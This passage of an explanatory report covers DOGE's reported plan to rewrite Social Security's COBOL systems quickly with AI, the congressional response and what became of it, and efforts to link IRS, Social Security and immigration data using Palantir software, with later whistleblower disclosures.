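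The checking is difficult because much of the code translates benefit law into calculations, including decades of exceptions for particular groups of people. The arithmetic can also go wrong. COBOL normally calculates in exact decimals, but many newer languages store fractions in binary by default, which can't represent ten cents exactly. Social Security rounds a worker's basic benefit down to a multiple of ten cents, so if the new program stores an amount very slightly too low, the rounding can take away a dime. One person would lose little, but the same mistake could affect millions of payments, and a misread exception could cost someone far more.

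### The senators' letter

Waldo Jaquith, a former government technologist, compared DOGE's schedule to cooking a turkey "in 20 minutes by putting it in a blast furnace". Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, quoted him that June in a letter to Frank Bisignano, who had become Social Security's commissioner in May. Warren and Wyden (2025) cited Kelly's article as their source for the plan. They called the goal of upgrading the systems "a worthy one" but feared that rushing the work would interrupt benefits. They calculated that errors in only 0.1 percent of payments could affect nearly 70,000 people.

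They also warned that the agency could permanently lose the wage histories it uses to calculate benefits, which the tax authorities could not fully replace. That seems less likely than wrong payments because, although a faulty program can damage the records it handles, a competent agency keeps backups.

The letter is good evidence that Congress took Kelly's reporting seriously, but it does little to confirm it. The senators attributed a long quotation to "experts", but all of it comes from one column by Jaquith, which MSNBC published four days after Kelly's article and which probably relied on it. Their evidence on DOGE's other work at Social Security was firmer. A new anti-fraud check had found fewer than two possible frauds in 110,000 cases, while changes to the telephone rules slowed claims processing by 25 percent. The agency's website had also crashed four times in ten days in March.

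Warren and Wyden asked eleven questions, including how many people working on the upgrade had any training in COBOL and whether anyone had changed or deleted program code that year. They wanted answers within a week. Bisignano does not seem to have replied publicly.

### The case for modernizing

DOGE had a reasonable case for addressing problems with Social Security's computers, and some of the agency's staff agreed. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, described officials who were excited when DOGE arrived. The agency's core software dated from the early 1980s, and thousands of paper records were still stored in former limestone mines. Leland Dudek, who soon became the agency's acting chief, taped a 20-foot diagram of its systems to the wall of the office where DOGE's team would work.

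AI was also making this sort of project cheaper. Engineers were using it to translate old, undocumented programs and to write manuals for them. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that modernizing a large financial company's transaction system would have cost more than $100 million three years earlier and now cost less than half that. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so its figures may be optimistic, but a plan to use AI on old code was not foolish in itself.

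According to Hager, though, DOGE mostly ignored the upgrades officials wanted and looked for proof of the fraud Musk and Trump had talked about. Dudek said the team thought Social Security should work "like a McDonald's or a bank". He spoke to ProPublica for 15 hours and had reason to blame DOGE, since he had helped it at first, but dozens of other insiders also contributed to the account.

This fits a little awkwardly with Kelly's article, because a team about to rebuild the whole code base should have been very interested in Dudek's diagram. Perhaps Davis and a few others wanted the rebuild while the people in the building were busy with something else. Kelly reported a plan, and her sources could have described it accurately even if DOGE never got far with it.

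### What happened to the COBOL

Bisignano described a different approach in written answers collected in the Senate Finance Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Frank Bisignano* (2025). Explaining how he had dealt with old computer systems as a financial executive, he wrote, "Many times, you keep what you have, build a middle layer". He would then put modern technology in front of that layer. A retiree might then use a new website or phone app while the old programs went on calculating the benefit. This is cheaper and safer than a rewrite, but the agency still has to maintain the old code.

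When Wyden asked him about COBOL, Bisignano promised only to study the system and produce a plan. He gave more detail to a House committee on June 25, two weeks after the senators' letter. Bisignano (2025), in *Statement for the Record*, asked for about $600 million more for information technology and listed the projects the money would support. The list included a "Modern Data Layer" between the applications people use and the stored records, but no rewrite of the COBOL.

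A year later, Social Security was hiring senior developers to write new COBOL applications as well as maintain old ones. It took applications through USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, from March to September 2026. The agency advertised the work with the line "This isn't your father's programming language!" and said its developers used generative AI tools to speed up their work. That September, it asked companies to bid for a large technology support contract. It was still running mainframe applications in COBOL and even older languages, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SSA Issues Solicitation for IT Support Services Contract Recompete*, though its long-term strategy was to retire old code.

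So DOGE did not replace the COBOL in months, or even in a year and a half. Kelly's article may have helped to stop the plan by alerting Congress, but there are other good explanations. A federal judge blocked DOGE from Social Security's systems that March, and the Supreme Court did not lift the block until June, according to the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE*. By then Musk had left the government and Bisignano had taken over Social Security.

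The plan would be less far-fetched technically today. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's tests of moving COBOL programs to other languages. Smith still considered translation only half the job, because the new program has to preserve the old one's rules and exact arithmetic and work reliably in daily use. Those were also the main risks in 2025, and DOGE's schedule left very little time to deal with them.

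### Linking tax, benefit and immigration records

Musk's recruits had plans for the government's data as well as its code. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over the technology branch of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies. In early 2025 he told his staff about an "AI-first" strategy that included AI tools to write government software and a central collection of contracts for AI to analyze. Kelly said Shedd and others at GSA had also described their main goal as centralizing data from across the government.

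From April, partly with Vittoria Elliott, she reported on what this might mean for immigrants. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, already holds a great deal of information about people who apply to live in the United States. But applicants may move after filling in the forms, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often has a newer address from their tax returns. Many immigrants who cannot get a Social Security number file returns using a taxpayer number from the IRS. Kelly explained in Democracy Now!'s *Palantir*, a broadcast interview from June 2025, that linking these records would make it much easier to find someone.

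At the IRS, DOGE's leaders had organized a "hackathon", a short, intensive programming session, to plan what they called a "mega API". An API lets one program request data from another. Each API normally covers one system, so a program that needs both tax returns and payment records might have to use two. The mega API was supposed to give selected users a single access point for all of the agency's data. Kelly's sources expected it to run on Foundry, software for linking and searching separate data systems. Foundry is made by Palantir, a data analysis company that Peter Thiel helped found.

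Software of this kind can search several agencies' records where they are stored, without first copying everything into one system. Suppose an immigration officer is looking for a man whose last known address is two years old. When the officer types in the man's name and date of birth, the software queries the immigration and tax systems, and each returns the records that seem to match. The software then compares details such as identification numbers to check whether the records belong to the same man, and shows the officer one profile with the newer address.

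A mistake in the matching can send officers to the wrong person's home. The risk is higher for common names, or when two agencies spell a foreign name differently.

### "Master database"

The headline on Kelly's April article was "DOGE Is Building a Master Database to Surveil and Track Immigrants". In June, she told Democracy Now! that the work seemed to have shifted from "one giant database" to unifying the data within each agency. If the IRS and DHS both used Foundry, she said, their systems could "talk to each other incredibly easily", and officials could search them together.

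She did not always distinguish the two ideas. Earlier in the same interview, she spoke of mixing tax and other data "into one database". She may have meant that some information was going into an existing immigration database while other systems were only being linked. The plans were changing as she reported on them. But "master database" was too definite for what she knew by June.

The difference between a central store and separate systems may not matter much to a person the government is looking for, since the officer sees the same address either way. It matters more for security and oversight. A thief who breaks into a central store can take everything at once. With separate systems, each agency can keep its own record of who searched for what, and can cut off another agency that misuses its access. These protections depend on the people in charge of them, and a single login that opens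 every system would remove much of the benefit.

When one of the hosts, Juan González, asked what checks there were on merging the data, Kelly answered, "we don't really know for sure". She said some of the contracts "haven't even been signed yet" and that she had not found a government-wide master plan. The unification was under way at the IRS but only under discussion at Social Security and DHS. Palantir did have a separate $30 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, to track migrants' movements in nearly real time.

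The other host, Amy Goodman, asked whether DOGE was taking people's data and giving it to a private company. Kelly replied that contractors such as Amazon and Google already had access to government data so they could build services for the government.

Palantir publicly denied in June 2025 that it was building a master database on Americans, and it says its customers control their own data. This is compatible with most of what Kelly described, because a government agency can own all the data and still use Palantir's software to search it in ways nobody could before.

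The administration's main argument for sharing data was that separate records make it easier to cheat the government, and Trump had ordered agencies in March to remove barriers to sharing data. Bisignano promised the House committee that Social Security would be an "outstanding partner" to other agencies through more data sharing. The argument has some merit, because a benefit agency that cannot see a person's current wages will sometimes pay too much. But people gave the IRS their addresses to pay tax, and some immigrants may stop filing if they think a return will help ICE find them.

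Kelly returned to Democracy Now! in July, the day after protests at Palantir's offices in several cities. In Democracy Now!'s *Purge Palantir*, protesters accused the company of complicity in genocide in Gaza as well as helping ICE. Kelly discussed only the company's government contracts. She thought companies like Palantir were "trying to find opportunity in this chaos" after DOGE's cuts. She called Palantir's software "fully capable of mass surveillance in this country", but did not say the government was already using it on everyone.

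Her most useful point was about the chief information officer, an obscure job that involves running an organization's computer systems and having a large say in who may use which data. Gregory Barbaccia, who had worked at Palantir for many years, had held that post for the whole federal government since January. Social Security's case supports her view of the job. Michael Russo became its chief information officer on February 3, and a whistleblower alleged that Bisignano had helped install him and other DOGE officials, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. Bisignano said he did not know Russo "as a DOGE person". Russo soon moved to an advisory role, but other former DOGE staff took permanent jobs at the agency, some as its top technology officials.

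### What came out later

The Washington Post also reported on DOGE's aim to pool federal data, in a May 2025 article co-written by Hannah Natanson. The government's later admissions mostly concerned Social Security.

A whistleblower complaint alleged that DOGE had put data from Numident, the agency's master file of people with Social Security numbers, on a vulnerable cloud server. In a September 2025 letter responding to the complaint, Bisignano (2025) told Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, that nobody had accessed, leaked or shared the data "in any unauthorized fashion".

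Four months later, on January 16, 2026, the agency had to correct what it had told a federal court about DOGE. FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* reports that the filing revealed DOGE staff had handled personal information in ways that violated an earlier court order. One of them had sent DOGE affiliates outside the agency an encrypted file that DHS believed to contain about 1,000 people's names and addresses. The agency still could not say for certain what data had gone out, which makes Bisignano's confidence hard to share, although the correction does not prove that anyone leaked Numident. When Crapo also asked for an explanation, Bisignano (2026) assured him that protecting personal information was "a top priority".

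The filing also supported part of what Kelly had said about voting records. In June 2025 she told Democracy Now! that, according to her sources, DOGE had downloaded voter data from states including Pennsylvania and Florida. Antonio Gracias, a friend of Musk's who worked on the project at Social Security, had said on a podcast that his team compared such records with the agency's data to look for illegal votes. Kelly doubted that "they found much". The agency has now disclosed that DOGE staff were in contact with an advocacy group that wanted to "overturn election results" in some states. This makes her account more believable, but it does not show how much data the staff compared.

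A more serious allegation surfaced in June 2026. A whistleblower described a DOGE plan to set off immigration enforcement by adding 2.7 million people to Social Security's Death Master File, which banks and government agencies use to check whether someone has died. A living person on that list can lose access to a bank account or benefits. Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Bisignano, Gracias and two other former DOGE staff members, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Press SSA Commissioner, Former DOGE Staffers on Alarming Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026). The 2.7 million figure is still an allegation, but The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Social Security had listed thousands of living migrants as dead.

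At his confirmation hearing, Bisignano had promised "a total review" of Social Security's databases for any damage DOGE had done. In July 2026, Wyden and Sheldon Whitehouse were still asking him for the results. A year earlier, they and Warren had introduced a bill to require an audit of every federal system DOGE had entered (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2026).

The IRS did agree to share data with ICE, and opponents challenged the agreement in court. When the Senate Finance Committee asked Bisignano about it in April 2026, he was chief executive of the IRS as well as commissioner of Social Security. FedScoop reported that he mostly avoided the questions because the courts were still considering whether the agreement was legal.
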